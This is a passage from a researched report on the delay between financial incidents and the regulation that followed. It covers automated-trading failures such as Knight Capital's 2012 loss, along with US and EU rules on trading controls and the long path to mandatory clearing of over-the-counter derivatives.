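The Google incident is the best starting point because it is the earliest US case on the list and has an exact date. Measured from then, the delay is 33 months. Nasdaq undid much of the damage, though, so a forecaster could reasonably consider the incident too minor to count. The first disaster of the kind the rule was meant to prevent came in August 2012, about a year after the rule began to apply, so measuring from that event gives a negative delay.

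The crash may still have sped up adoption of the Market Access Rule, since the SEC never adopted its earlier proposal to ban flash orders. But the ban had determined opponents and the rule had few, so the two proposals would probably have had different outcomes even without a crash.

### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about 10 per cent of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August that year, a mistake in updating its software caused it to lose more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

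Knight used an automatic router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

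In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start handling small investors' orders on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight ran the router on eight servers, and a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of them. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

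When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which never stopped because it had no working counter. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning.

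In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10 per cent. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Knight's pre-trade controls checked orders before they reached the router, but not the orders the router sent out. A price cap in the router did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no program stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Even an automatic limit of $200 million would have stopped the router at about 3 per cent of the positions it finally built. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff did not usually read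 them.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them. The SEC (2013) said it was the first case under the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the loss, which had pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). By then Knight had merged with the high-frequency trading firm GETCO to form KCG.

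The SEC found that Knight had been in breach since 14 July 2011, the day the rule first applied. The 2012 certificate from Knight's chief executive did not state that the firm's controls complied. A firm may therefore change its conduct long after a rule first applies, or not at all, and outsiders will find it much harder to date that change than the rule's application.

### Regulation SCI

The SEC's next technology rule applied to exchanges. Since 1989 the SEC had asked them to follow voluntary principles on the capacity and security of their computer systems, and its staff had inspected them for compliance. In September 2004 GAO reported that some participants had not acted adequately on the staff's recommendations and urged the SEC to make compliance mandatory. The SEC took more than eight years to propose such a rule.

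Several trading systems failed shortly before the proposal. In March 2012, software at BATS, then the third-largest US exchange operator, broke down during the company's own share offering. On 18 May, Nasdaq's systems delayed the start of trading in Facebook shares, and the bank UBS later reported a loss of $356 million from the offering. Knight's failure followed in August. The SEC held a public discussion of trading technology in October.

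The SEC proposed Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI, in March 2013. While it considered the comments, a fault in the system that distributes prices for Nasdaq-listed shares stopped trading in all of them for more than three hours. The commissioners adopted the rule unanimously on 19 November 2014, according to Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts New Regulation to Govern the Technology Systems* (2014). Exchanges, clearing agencies (which settle trades) and the larger off-exchange trading systems had to comply by 3 November 2015 and start joint tests of their emergency plans by 3 November 2016, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity*. The rule requires them to write policies for keeping their systems reliable, to correct faults and report them to the SEC, and to review their systems every year.

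The rule leaves out ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight. The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014) records the argument over this. The New York Stock Exchange wanted the SEC to include market makers and other brokers that fill orders themselves, since they handled more trading than some of the systems the rule covered. The exchange also pointed out that the Market Access Rule requires risk controls but does not address whether the systems that run them are reliable. Brokers answered that existing rules already covered them and that a failure at one firm would not stop the market. KCG, Knight's successor, was one of the firms that opposed including market makers.

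The SEC said it would need a separate proposal to add brokers. In 2023 it proposed extending the rule to more firms, including the largest brokers. It withdrew this and 13 other proposals on 12 June 2025 (Mikkelson and Occhipinto, 2025, *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisors, Funds and Broker-Dealers*). The SEC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* states that any new attempt would require a new proposal.

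The Facebook offering is the most suitable incident from which to measure the delay before Regulation SCI, because a fault at an exchange cost other firms hundreds of millions of dollars on a known day. The rule applied 42 months later. GAO's warning came 11 years before the rule applied, and by then the voluntary version had been in place for 26 years. Because of that long voluntary period, many exchanges already had the required policies, which is one reason the SEC thought nine months was enough time to prepare after the rule took effect.

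### Regulation Automated Trading

The SEC's rules cover shares and options on them, while the CFTC oversees futures, where the flash crash began. After the crash, the two agencies worked together on controls for automated trading. In September 2013 the CFTC published a concept release in which it asked whether its rules needed to change. On 17 December 2015 it published a full proposal, Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which the commissioners had approved unanimously.

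The proposal would have required pre-trade controls at three points: the trading firm, the broker that clears its trades, and the exchange. One set of checks could then catch an error that another missed. Some trading firms would also have had to register with the CFTC for the first time, although they held no customers' money. They would have had to keep the source code of their trading programs and give it to the CFTC on request, without a subpoena.

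The source code provision drew fierce opposition. A trading firm's code contains its strategy, which a rival could copy or trade against if it obtained the code. The proposal would have let regulators obtain code without a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court before handing anything over. But investigators may need the code to explain a failure. The Knight case gives some support to both views. The SEC's findings depended on changes Knight had made to its code seven years earlier, which only careful records could show. However, the SEC established those changes in an investigation after the event, where regulators can already issue subpoenas.

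Commenters also criticized the rest of the proposal. The CFTC received 54 letters, held a public meeting in June 2016 and reopened the comment period, which brought 19 more letters, all expressing concern. In November 2016 it published a supplement that reduced the levels of control from three to two. Under the supplement, the commissioners would have had to approve any demand for source code, but the agency still would not have needed a subpoena. Another 27 letters followed, and many of the objections were the same. J. Christopher Giancarlo, who had voted against the supplement, became the agency's acting chair in January 2017. The CFTC took no further formal step on the proposal for three and a half years.

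On 25 June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal. Their statements appear with the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). Heath Tarbert, the chair, argued that the proposal wrongly assumed automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading. It would also have fixed a list of controls drawn up in 2015, although futures volumes had since grown by more than half and computers had become far more powerful. Tarbert thought exchanges understood these risks better than the CFTC did and should choose their own controls, as long as the agency could punish unreasonable choices. Brian Quintenz went further. He called the source code provision "likely unconstitutional" and argued that firms' own interest in avoiding losses already dealt with most of the risk. Dawn Stump also voted for withdrawal.

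Knight's history counts against Quintenz's argument. The firm had a strong incentive to avoid a loss that nearly destroyed it, yet it left old code on its servers and an account limit unenforced. His argument is stronger for the industry as a whole, since a trade association's surveys found that exchanges and trading firms widely adopted risk controls after 2010 without a CFTC rule requiring them.

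In his dissent, Rostin Behnam cited Knight and a more recent episode. In autumn 2019 the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on interest rates, reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange responded by raising its penalties and disconnecting repeat offenders. Behnam thought it had acted well, but that a CFTC rule limiting messages could have prevented the episode. He also objected to the vote itself, because agencies rarely vote to withdraw an old proposal and he feared that doing so would encourage later majorities to withdraw proposals they disliked. Dan Berkovitz, the other dissenter, accepted that parts of Regulation AT had perhaps gone too far, but saw no reason to discard its risk controls too.

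The CFTC proposed a replacement, the Electronic Trading Risk Principles, the same day. It adopted them by a 4–1 vote on 8 December 2020, with Behnam again opposed, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Electronic Trading Rules* (2020). Futures exchanges had to comply by 12 July 2021. An exchange must have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, must run pre-trade controls on all electronic orders, and must promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption.

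Behnam noted that the principles were three sentences long, while Regulation AT had taken up more than six pages. He argued that they required nothing new of exchanges, yet were vague enough to let the CFTC demand almost anything later. Quintenz agreed that they would write existing practice into law, but saw this as an advantage. Berkovitz had suspected in June that they would have no practical effect, but he voted for the final version. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, he explained that the final version kept the CFTC's power to interpret and enforce the standards, and that reports of disruptions would help its staff learn which controls worked.

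Supporters and critics agreed that exchanges already did most of what the principles require, so the date the principles began to apply is weak evidence of when conduct changed. The principles do not bind trading firms directly, so US futures law still has no equivalent of the registration and firm-level controls that the CFTC proposed in 2015.

### Germany and MiFID II

European law did impose such duties on trading firms, and Germany acted first. Its High-Frequency Trading Act came into force on 15 May 2013, about eight months after the government approved a draft. The act required high-frequency firms that traded on German exchanges with their own money to get a licence from BaFin, the financial regulator. Firms already in the market had six or nine months to apply, depending on whether they were members of an exchange or traded through one. Algorithmic traders also had to have controls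 against faulty orders, and exchanges had to charge extra for excessive numbers of orders. BaFin could ask a firm to describe its trading strategies and the limits in its systems.

The EU included similar rules in MiFID II, a revision of its main law on investment services, the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive. The Commission proposed the revision in October 2011, 17 months after the flash crash. In the meantime, the European Securities and Markets Authority issued non-binding guidelines on automated trading, which applied from May 2012. National regulators could decline to follow them if they explained why. The Parliament and the Council adopted the directive in May 2014, and firms were to comply from 3 January 2017.

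In February 2016 the Commission proposed to postpone that date by a year, and legislators agreed in June. The Authority had to collect data from about 300 trading venues on some 15 million financial instruments, and the computer systems for this would not be ready. The problem had little to do with algorithmic trading, but the rules on it were delayed too because one application date covered nearly the whole package. Germany had avoided this risk by passing a short law on a single subject. MiFID II applied from 3 January 2018.

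Article 17 of the directive requires algorithmic traders to have resilient systems with enough capacity and with limits that stop erroneous orders. Firms must test and monitor their systems, plan for failures, and tell their national regulator and the exchange that they use algorithms to trade. The regulator may ask a firm to describe its strategies, trading limits and tests. High-frequency firms must keep a record of every order, including cancelled ones. A firm whose algorithm acts as a market maker must sign an agreement with the exchange to quote prices for a set share of trading hours, which addresses the sudden withdrawals of May 2010. Brokers that give customers direct access must check those customers' orders, much as the Market Access Rule requires.

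A technical standard adds detailed requirements that correspond closely to Knight's mistakes. Firms have to record each important change to their trading software and who made and approved it. They also need a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

Europe obtained much of what the CFTC gave up, including registration and access to information about strategies. European legislators asked for descriptions of algorithms but did not include a specific duty to hand over source code in the directive, which avoided the most contentious point in the American debate. The comparison is imperfect because EU firms also had fewer ways to stop a law than US firms had to stop an agency's proposal.

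As in Knight's case, the controls have not prevented every error. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London, where the UK had kept the MiFID II rules after leaving the EU, meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the remaining $189 billion through to a selling algorithm. The algorithm sold slowly enough that the trader was able to cancel the order after $1.4 billion of sales, but share prices in several European countries fell sharply for a few minutes.

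### The delays

The table gives delays to the nearest month. No clear European incident prompted the European rules, so the table measures their delays from the US flash crash, which had made automated trading an urgent subject in Europe too. For the Market Access Rule, the table shows both possible starting dates and uses the date when the rule's main part began to apply.

| Rule | Clock starts | Adopted | First applied | Start to adoption | Start to application |
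|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule | Google trades, 30 September 2008 | 3 November 2010 | 14 July 2011 | 25 | 33 |
| Market Access Rule | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 3 November 2010 | 14 July 2011 | 6 | 14 |
| Regulation SCI | Facebook offering, 18 May 2012 | 19 November 2014 | 3 November 2015 | 30 | 42 |
| Regulation AT | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Withdrawn 25 June 2020 | Never | None | None |
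| Electronic Trading Risk Principles | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 8 December 2020 | 12 July 2021 | 127 | 134 |
| German High-Frequency Trading Act | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 7 May 2013 | 15 May 2013 | 36 | 36 |
| MiFID II, Article 17 | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 15 May 2014 | 3 January 2018 | 48 | 92 |

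## Over-the-counter derivatives, from the 1994 losses to mandatory clearing

Rules on over-the-counter derivatives took far longer to arrive than rules on automated trading, most of which came within a few years of the flash crash. Companies announced large public losses on these derivatives in 1994, but no US firm had to put a swap through a clearing house until 2013. In 1998 one agency asked whether the market needed new rules, but three others objected, and in 2000 Congress put most of the market beyond regulators' reach.

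### Swaps, credit default swaps and clearing houses

Companies use derivatives to protect themselves against changes in prices or interest rates (hedging) or to bet on those changes. Futures are derivatives that trade on exchanges with standard terms, so buyers and sellers only have to agree on a price. Over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives are private deals, usually between a customer and a dealer such as a large bank, and the two sides can negotiate almost every term.

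The most common over-the-counter derivative is the interest rate swap. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at a rate that moves with the market. It agrees to pay a bank a fixed 5 per cent a year on $100 million and to receive the market rate in return. If the market rate rises to 6 per cent, the bank pays the company $1 million that year, which covers the extra interest on its loan. If the rate falls to 4 per cent, the company pays the bank $1 million.

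The parties never exchange the $100 million. They use this notional amount only to calculate payments. Totals for the OTC market usually add up notional amounts, so they greatly overstate the money at risk. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) put the notional value of the main interest rate and currency contracts at $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, but estimated their market value at about $860 billion, or 3 per cent of that.

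A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. An investor who owns $10 million of a company's bonds might pay a dealer 1 per cent, or $100,000, a year for protection. If the company defaults and its bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the dealer pays the investor $6 million. Unlike with most insurance, the buyer does not have to own the bonds.

The value of a private contract depends on whether the party that owes money on it can pay. Suppose that after a change in interest rates, dealer A owes dealer B $100 million, B owes C $100 million, and C owes D $100 million. B and C look safe because each is owed as much as it owes and has $60 million of its own capital. Then A fails and pays nothing. B can pay C only $60 million, so B fails too. C covers the missing $40 million from its capital and pays D in full, which leaves C only $20 million to absorb further losses.

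When A and B agree a swap, a central clearing house replaces it with two contracts, one with A and one with B. Suppose A owes B $100 million, B owes C the same amount, and C owes D the same amount. If all three swaps are cleared, the clearing house can cancel what B and C owe against what they are owed, so that A owes the clearing house $100 million and the clearing house owes D $100 million. The clearing house also collects collateral, called margin, from its members in advance. If it holds $70 million from A when A fails, it is $30 million short. It takes this from a fund to which all members have contributed, so B, C and D lose $10 million each and none of them fails.

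Most of the protection in this example comes from the margin, which two dealers can also demand from each other without a clearing house. But two dealers on their own cannot cancel debts across the whole group or see what everyone else owes. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet closed out Lehman's $9 trillion of interest rate swaps using only part of the margin it held, and its other members lost nothing. A badly run clearing house, however, could hurt all its members at once.

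### The losses of 1994

In February 1994 the US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates after several years of declines. *Untangling the derivatives mess* (Loomis, 1995) describes what happened to companies that had bet on rates falling further.

In November 1993 the household goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) signed a five-year, $200 million swap with Bankers Trust, a New York bank that specialised in complicated derivatives. At best, the swap would save P&G 0.75 percentage points of interest, or $1.5 million a year. In return, P&G would pay much more if US government bond yields rose over the next six months. The five-year yield rose from 5 to 6.7 per cent, and P&G ended up with a rate 14.12 percentage points above the ordinary rate for its short-term borrowing, or about $28 million a year. It also lost money on a smaller swap tied to German interest rates.

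P&G announced a loss of $157 million before tax on 12 April 1994, according to The CFO (1999). It sued Bankers Trust for hiding the risks. Bankers Trust replied that P&G had understood them, and the economist Merton Miller joked that "Procter is the widow, and Gamble is the orphan". The two companies settled in May 1996. The bank said P&G would pay it $35 million in cash, according to *Procter & Gamble Reaches Accord With Bankers Trust* (Los Angeles Times).

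Gibson Greetings, a greeting card company in Cincinnati, announced its losses a week after P&G. It had first used swaps to turn $30 million of fixed-rate debt into floating-rate debt, hoping to pay less interest, and then kept trading until its derivatives had a notional value of $167.5 million. Gibson had little idea how much it was losing, because staff at Bankers Trust's securities unit understated its losses between October 1992 and March 1994, as the SEC found in *In the Matter of Gibson Greetings, Inc* (1995). In a call the bank recorded, a managing director there said the bank had told Gibson its loss was $8.1 million when the real figure was $14 million.

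In December 1994 the SEC and CFTC jointly fined Bankers Trust $10 million. The bank also signed an agreement with the Federal Reserve that entitled customers with highly leveraged contracts to a daily valuation. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chair, told the Senate that other dealers should not treat the agreement as a general standard.

The biggest loss of the year had less to do with OTC contracts. Orange County, California, went bankrupt on 6 December 1994 after its investment fund lost about $1.5 billion, according to the SEC's *Report of Investigation in the Matter of County of Orange, California* (1996). The fund held almost no derivative contracts, as Loomis (1995) explained in *The culprits of Orange County*, although headlines blamed derivatives. The county's treasurer had borrowed heavily to turn $7.6 billion of deposits into a portfolio of about $20 billion. Roughly $8 billion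 of this was in structured notes, which are bonds whose interest follows a formula. The treasurer's borrowing caused most of the loss when rates rose.

P&G's announcement is the best starting point for measuring the delay, because it has an exact date and the loss came entirely from OTC contracts. The German company Metallgesellschaft had needed more than $2 billion of help from about 120 banks a few months earlier, but it had traded oil futures on an exchange as well as private contracts. One objection to starting with P&G is that its loss hurt only the company and its shareholders, and did not threaten the financial system.

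### GAO's warning

GAO had been studying that wider danger at Congress's request, and it published its report on 18 May 1994, five weeks after P&G's announcement. Charles Bowsher, who headed GAO, summarised it for a House subcommittee the next day. In *Financial Derivatives*, Bowsher (1994) said that much of the US market depended on 15 closely linked dealers. If one of them failed suddenly, the losses could reach other dealers and insured banks, and taxpayers might have to pay for a rescue. He also pointed out that no federal agency oversaw the insurance companies' affiliates that dealt in derivatives, although insurers' use of derivatives had doubled between 1990 and 1992.

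GAO recommended that Congress require federal regulation of all major OTC dealers. In June, GAO also testified on H.R. 4503, a House bill that would have required regulators to set consistent standards for capital, accounting and disclosure. Congress did not enact the bill. At Senate hearings in January 1995, the heads of the main financial regulators said they needed no new powers, and most Republicans on the committee, whose party had just won control of Congress, did not want to legislate.

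Regulators did respond in other ways. Banking agencies tightened their capital rules, and companies had to say in their annual reports why they used derivatives. In March 1995 six large securities firms agreed to a voluntary framework for measuring their risks and reporting them to the SEC and CFTC. GAO lists the main recommendation of its *Financial Derivatives* (1994) as not implemented, explaining that the firms' voluntary action, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", had removed the urgency. At the time, however, GAO's follow-up report, *Financial Derivatives* (1996), found that many of its concerns remained valid.

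### The CFTC's questions in 1998

The next dispute concerned the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces. The Act required futures to trade on an exchange, and a court could refuse to enforce a future that did not. The Act did not define a future, and swaps resembled futures in some ways, so the losing side of a swap might argue in court that the contract was illegal and that it owed nothing.

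In 1992 Congress gave the CFTC the power to remove this risk, and in January 1993 the agency exempted most swaps, as GAO's *The Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) explains. The exemption covered only swaps between institutions or wealthy individuals, and the contracts could not be standardised or traded on anything like an exchange. Each side also had to take the other's creditworthiness into account, which ruled out the kind of clearing house that futures exchanges used. Swaps on company shares and bonds remained at risk, because Congress had not let the CFTC exempt futures on those securities.

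Brooksley Born, who became the CFTC's chair in 1996, doubted that the 1993 arrangements still suited a market that had grown so much. In April 1998 she raised the subject with the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. The Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes handwritten notes of the meeting by an unknown author. According to the notes, Treasury secretary Robert Rubin said the industry was "petrified", and that the Treasury would publicly deny the CFTC's jurisdiction if Born asked for comments on regulation. Greenspan feared that the business would move to London.

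The CFTC published its questions anyway, in a concept release on 7 May 1998. The agency asked whether dealers in OTC derivatives should have to register, hold capital, keep records and report their trades, and how clearing houses for swaps should work. It wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind", that its exemptions remained in force, and that any new restriction would not apply to existing contracts.

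The *Joint Statement* by Rubin, Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt (1998), issued the same day, expressed "grave concerns" and questioned the CFTC's authority. In June the three officials sent Congress a bill that would bar the CFTC from making new rules on swaps while the Working Group studied the market. The SEC (1998) told a congressional subcommittee that ordinary swaps were not futures and that nothing had happened since 1994 to justify a new system of regulation. *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (Born, 1998) said a similar House bill would stop the CFTC from acting in an emergency. By the end of July Born had promised not to propose new rules before Congress met again the next year.

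### Long-Term Capital Management and the 2000 Act

Within weeks, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed. LTCM was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy investors and institutions. Its assets were more than 25 times its capital, and it also held OTC derivatives with a notional value of over $1 trillion. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, the fund lost most of its capital. On 23 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 banks and securities firms, which put in $3.6 billion to rescue it.

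A month later Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps for six months. It put the ban in a huge spending bill, which the Senate passed by 65 votes to 29, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 612*. Senators who objected only to the ban would have had to vote against funding much of the government to oppose it.

The Working Group's report on the fund, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (April 1999), identified excessive borrowing as the main problem. It recommended more disclosure, better risk management by lenders, and more power for regulators to get information from dealers' unregulated affiliates. It did not recommend regulating hedge funds directly. Born signed the report with the other three members and left the CFTC in June.

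In November 1999 the Working Group, including the CFTC's new chair, unanimously recommended excluding many OTC derivatives from the CFTC's authority. Congress followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Bill Clinton signed on 21 December 2000. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, wrote that the act codified the unregulated status of certain derivatives. Swaps between large or professional parties fell outside most of the Commodity Exchange Act. The SEC kept its power to punish fraud in swaps on securities, but could not require anyone to register them.

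The Act also made voluntary clearing easier, since a swap no longer lost its legal protection if it went through a clearing house. But neither agency could require firms to use one.

### Two readings of 1998

Many people now think that powerful officials silenced a warning, with good reason, judging by the records. Rubin objected before the CFTC had proposed any rules. Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, wrote in an email that the Treasury's draft testimony made the department sound as if it "wants to protect the traders from regulation". She also noted that, by the Treasury's argument, nobody could ever discuss regulating a market, because discussion might unsettle it. Rubin later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for Congress, that he had not opposed regulating derivatives but that the industry's opposition was too strong to overcome.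 Clinton said in 2010 that his advisers had been wrong about derivatives and that he had been wrong to listen to them.

The officials said they were protecting existing contracts. Lawrence Summers, then deputy Treasury secretary, argued in his July 1998 *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry* that the CFTC could regulate swaps only if they were futures. If they were futures, swaps on company shares and bonds were illegal, because the CFTC had no power to exempt them. A bank that owed a pension fund $50 million on a share swap could then cite the CFTC's position to argue that the contract was void, and the fund would not be sure of getting its money.

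The legal risk was real, since Congress had passed a law in 1992 partly to reduce it, but it was probably less urgent than the Treasury claimed. GAO reported in 1999, citing an industry association, that no swap had ever been found to be a future. Summers's evidence that the CFTC's questions were doing harm was mostly reports that dealers had pulled back from some business or that companies were delaying deals.

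Legal certainty also explains only part of what Congress did in 2000. Congress could have declared existing contracts enforceable and let regulators write rules for new ones, but instead it made the contracts enforceable and took away most of the power to regulate them. The argument for removing that power, which Summers had also made to the Senate, was that most parties to these contracts were sophisticated institutions that could protect themselves against fraud and against each other's insolvency. Two months after he testified, LTCM's lenders, which included some of the world's largest banks, had failed to protect themselves.

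It is harder to show that the CFTC would have prevented the 2008 crisis if the others had left it alone. Credit default swaps did much of the damage at the insurer AIG, and Summers had listed credit derivatives among the contracts that the CFTC could not exempt, so regulating them properly would probably have taken a new law. In 1998 the CFTC was still asking questions and was years away from a binding rule. But the opposition closed off the most likely route to a rule, so regulators knew less about the market as it grew.

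### AIG and the G20 pledge

The notional value of OTC derivatives worldwide rose from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008, according to Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission figures cited by the Project On Government Oversight. A subsidiary of AIG had sold banks and other investors credit default swaps on bundles of mortgage loans, and its exposure to mortgage-related products through derivatives was $79 billion. AIG had put up little or no collateral at the start, but many of the contracts required it to post collateral later if the mortgage products lost value or rating agencies downgraded AIG.

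Both happened. Rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, and AIG could not raise the cash its customers demanded. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. This was the kind of taxpayer rescue that Bowsher had warned about, and it began in an insurer's derivatives business. The gap he described had partly closed by then, because the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, had become responsible for supervising AIG as a group. Having a federal supervisor was not enough, because the agency did not recognise the danger in time.

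In September 2009, at a summit in Pittsburgh, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed that firms should clear all standardised OTC derivatives centrally by the end of 2012. They also promised to move trading in these contracts to exchanges or electronic platforms where appropriate, require firms to report all contracts to central databases, and set higher capital requirements for uncleared contracts. In 2011 they added margin requirements for uncleared contracts.

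### Dodd-Frank and the first clearing mandates

Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act, signed on 21 July 2010, reversed the main choices that Congress had made in 2000. Swap dealers had to register with regulators, hold capital and report their trades, and firms had to clear any type of swap that regulators designated. The SEC became responsible for security-based swaps, which depend on the debt or shares of one company or a narrow group of companies. The CFTC became responsible for all other swaps, a US market of roughly $400 trillion according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission*.

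Companies outside finance could still use uncleared swaps to hedge their business risks, because lawmakers accepted that an airline or a food company might struggle to find cash for margin every time prices moved. The exemption covers only hedging, so a company that uses swaps to bet on interest rates, as P&G and Gibson did, cannot rely on it.

Congress told the agencies to finish most of the derivatives rules within 360 days, by July 2011, and they missed the deadline. That autumn, GlobalMarkets' *Financial Regulation* reported that US progress seemed to have stalled.

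In July 2012 the SEC and CFTC agreed on a definition of a swap. On 28 November the CFTC adopted its first clearing mandate, for common interest rate swaps in four currencies and for credit default swaps on some indexes of companies. Dealers and the most active funds had to start clearing new trades on 11 March 2013, other financial firms that June, and most remaining firms in September.

The CFTC had chosen contracts that clearing houses already handled and that dealers traded in large numbers, so it could require clearing without building a new system, much as the stock exchanges had reused existing powers for their trading pauses in 2010. Japan's first clearing mandate took effect even earlier, on 1 November 2012, making it one of the few countries to meet the G20's deadline.

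### Europe's later dates

The European Commission proposed the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) in September 2010, two months after Obama signed Dodd-Frank, and legislators adopted it on 4 July 2012. It came into force six weeks later, but firms did not yet have to clear any contracts. The European Securities and Markets Authority and national regulators first had to authorise clearing houses under the new law. The Authority then had to consult on each type of contract before drafting a technical standard.

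The Commission adopted the first standard in August 2015, and clearing houses' members had to start clearing interest rate swaps in four currencies on 21 June 2016. Larger financial firms followed in December 2016. Legislators and regulators then repeatedly postponed the date for smaller firms, and in 2019 an amendment exempted the smallest financial firms. Pension funds were temporarily exempt because they hold mostly bonds and would have had trouble raising cash for margin. That exemption was due to end in 2015 but, after several extensions, ended in June 2023.

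Europe adopted its law almost two years after the United States and began requiring clearing more than three years after. EMIR came into force in August 2012, seven months before the CFTC's first mandate, but no European firm had to clear a swap under it for almost four more years. A forecaster who measured Europe's response only up to EMIR's entry into force would wrongly conclude that Europe had moved faster than the CFTC.

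### Uncleared contracts and the SEC's rules

A clearing house needs regular prices to calculate margin, and many swaps are too unusual to have them. AIG's mortgage contracts were among these, so mandatory clearing would not have covered them. In September 2013 an international group of banking and securities regulators agreed that dealers should exchange margin on such contracts from December 2015. In 2015 the group postponed the start to September 2016 and planned to extend the requirement to smaller firms in stages.

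US bank regulators and the CFTC adopted matching rules in late 2015, which applied to the largest dealers from 1 September 2016. The EU started five months later. Regulators postponed the final stages during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the last group of smaller firms did not have to start posting initial margin, the collateral that covers possible future losses, until September 2022.

The SEC was slowest. It adopted its main rules for dealers in security-based swaps between 2015 and 2019, and dealers had to comply from 6 October 2021. The SEC wanted all the rules in place before any dealer had to register, so the slowest rule delayed the rest. It may also have felt less urgency because the market for security-based swaps is much smaller than the swaps market the CFTC regulates. But a swap on a single mortgage security, like many of AIG's, would probably fall under the SEC's rules. By the end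 of 2024, more than 16 years after AIG's rescue, the SEC had still not required firms to clear any type of security-based swap.

### How much regulators had finished, and when

The law firm Davis Polk tracked all the rules that Dodd-Frank required agencies to write, including those on banking and mortgages. Agencies had finished about 39 per cent of them by July 2013, 52 per cent by July 2014, 63 per cent by July 2015 and 70 per cent by July 2016. The CFTC was somewhat ahead of that average. Mankad and colleagues found that it had finalized about 80 per cent of its proposals by April 2016.

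The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, tracked progress in its 24 member jurisdictions. By 2019, ten years after the Pittsburgh summit, almost all required firms to report OTC trades. Eighteen had a framework for mandatory clearing in force, 16 had margin rules for uncleared contracts, and 13 had rules on trading platforms.

In 2017 the Board estimated that clearing houses handled about 60 per cent of outstanding interest rate derivatives, up from about a quarter at the end of 2008. For credit default swaps the share had risen from about 5 to 28 per cent. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because dealers had promised regulators before Dodd-Frank to clear more trades, and the new capital rules made uncleared contracts more expensive.

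Moschella and Tsingou (2013), in *Conclusions*, argued that financial reform after 2008 had been slow and had mostly adjusted existing policies instead of changing their goals. They warned that political attention would fade before regulators finished. They were right about the pace, and the later postponements in Europe fit their warning. But they wrote before most of the derivatives rules applied, and replacing a law that barred regulation with one that required clearing was more than an adjustment.

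### The delays

The table shows how many years passed before each rule first applied, counting from three dates: P&G's announcement on 12 April 1994, the CFTC's concept release on 7 May 1998, and the AIG rescue on 16 September 2008.

| Rule | Adopted | First applied | From 1994 | From 1998 | From 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clearing mandate (CFTC) | 28 November 2012 | 11 March 2013 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
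| EU clearing mandate | 6 August 2015 | 21 June 2016 | 22.2 | 18.1 | 7.8 |
| US margin for uncleared swaps | late 2015 | 1 September 2016 | 22.4 | 18.3 | 8.0 |
| SEC rules for security-based swap dealers | 2015–2019 | 6 October 2021 | 27.5 | 23.4 | 13.1 |

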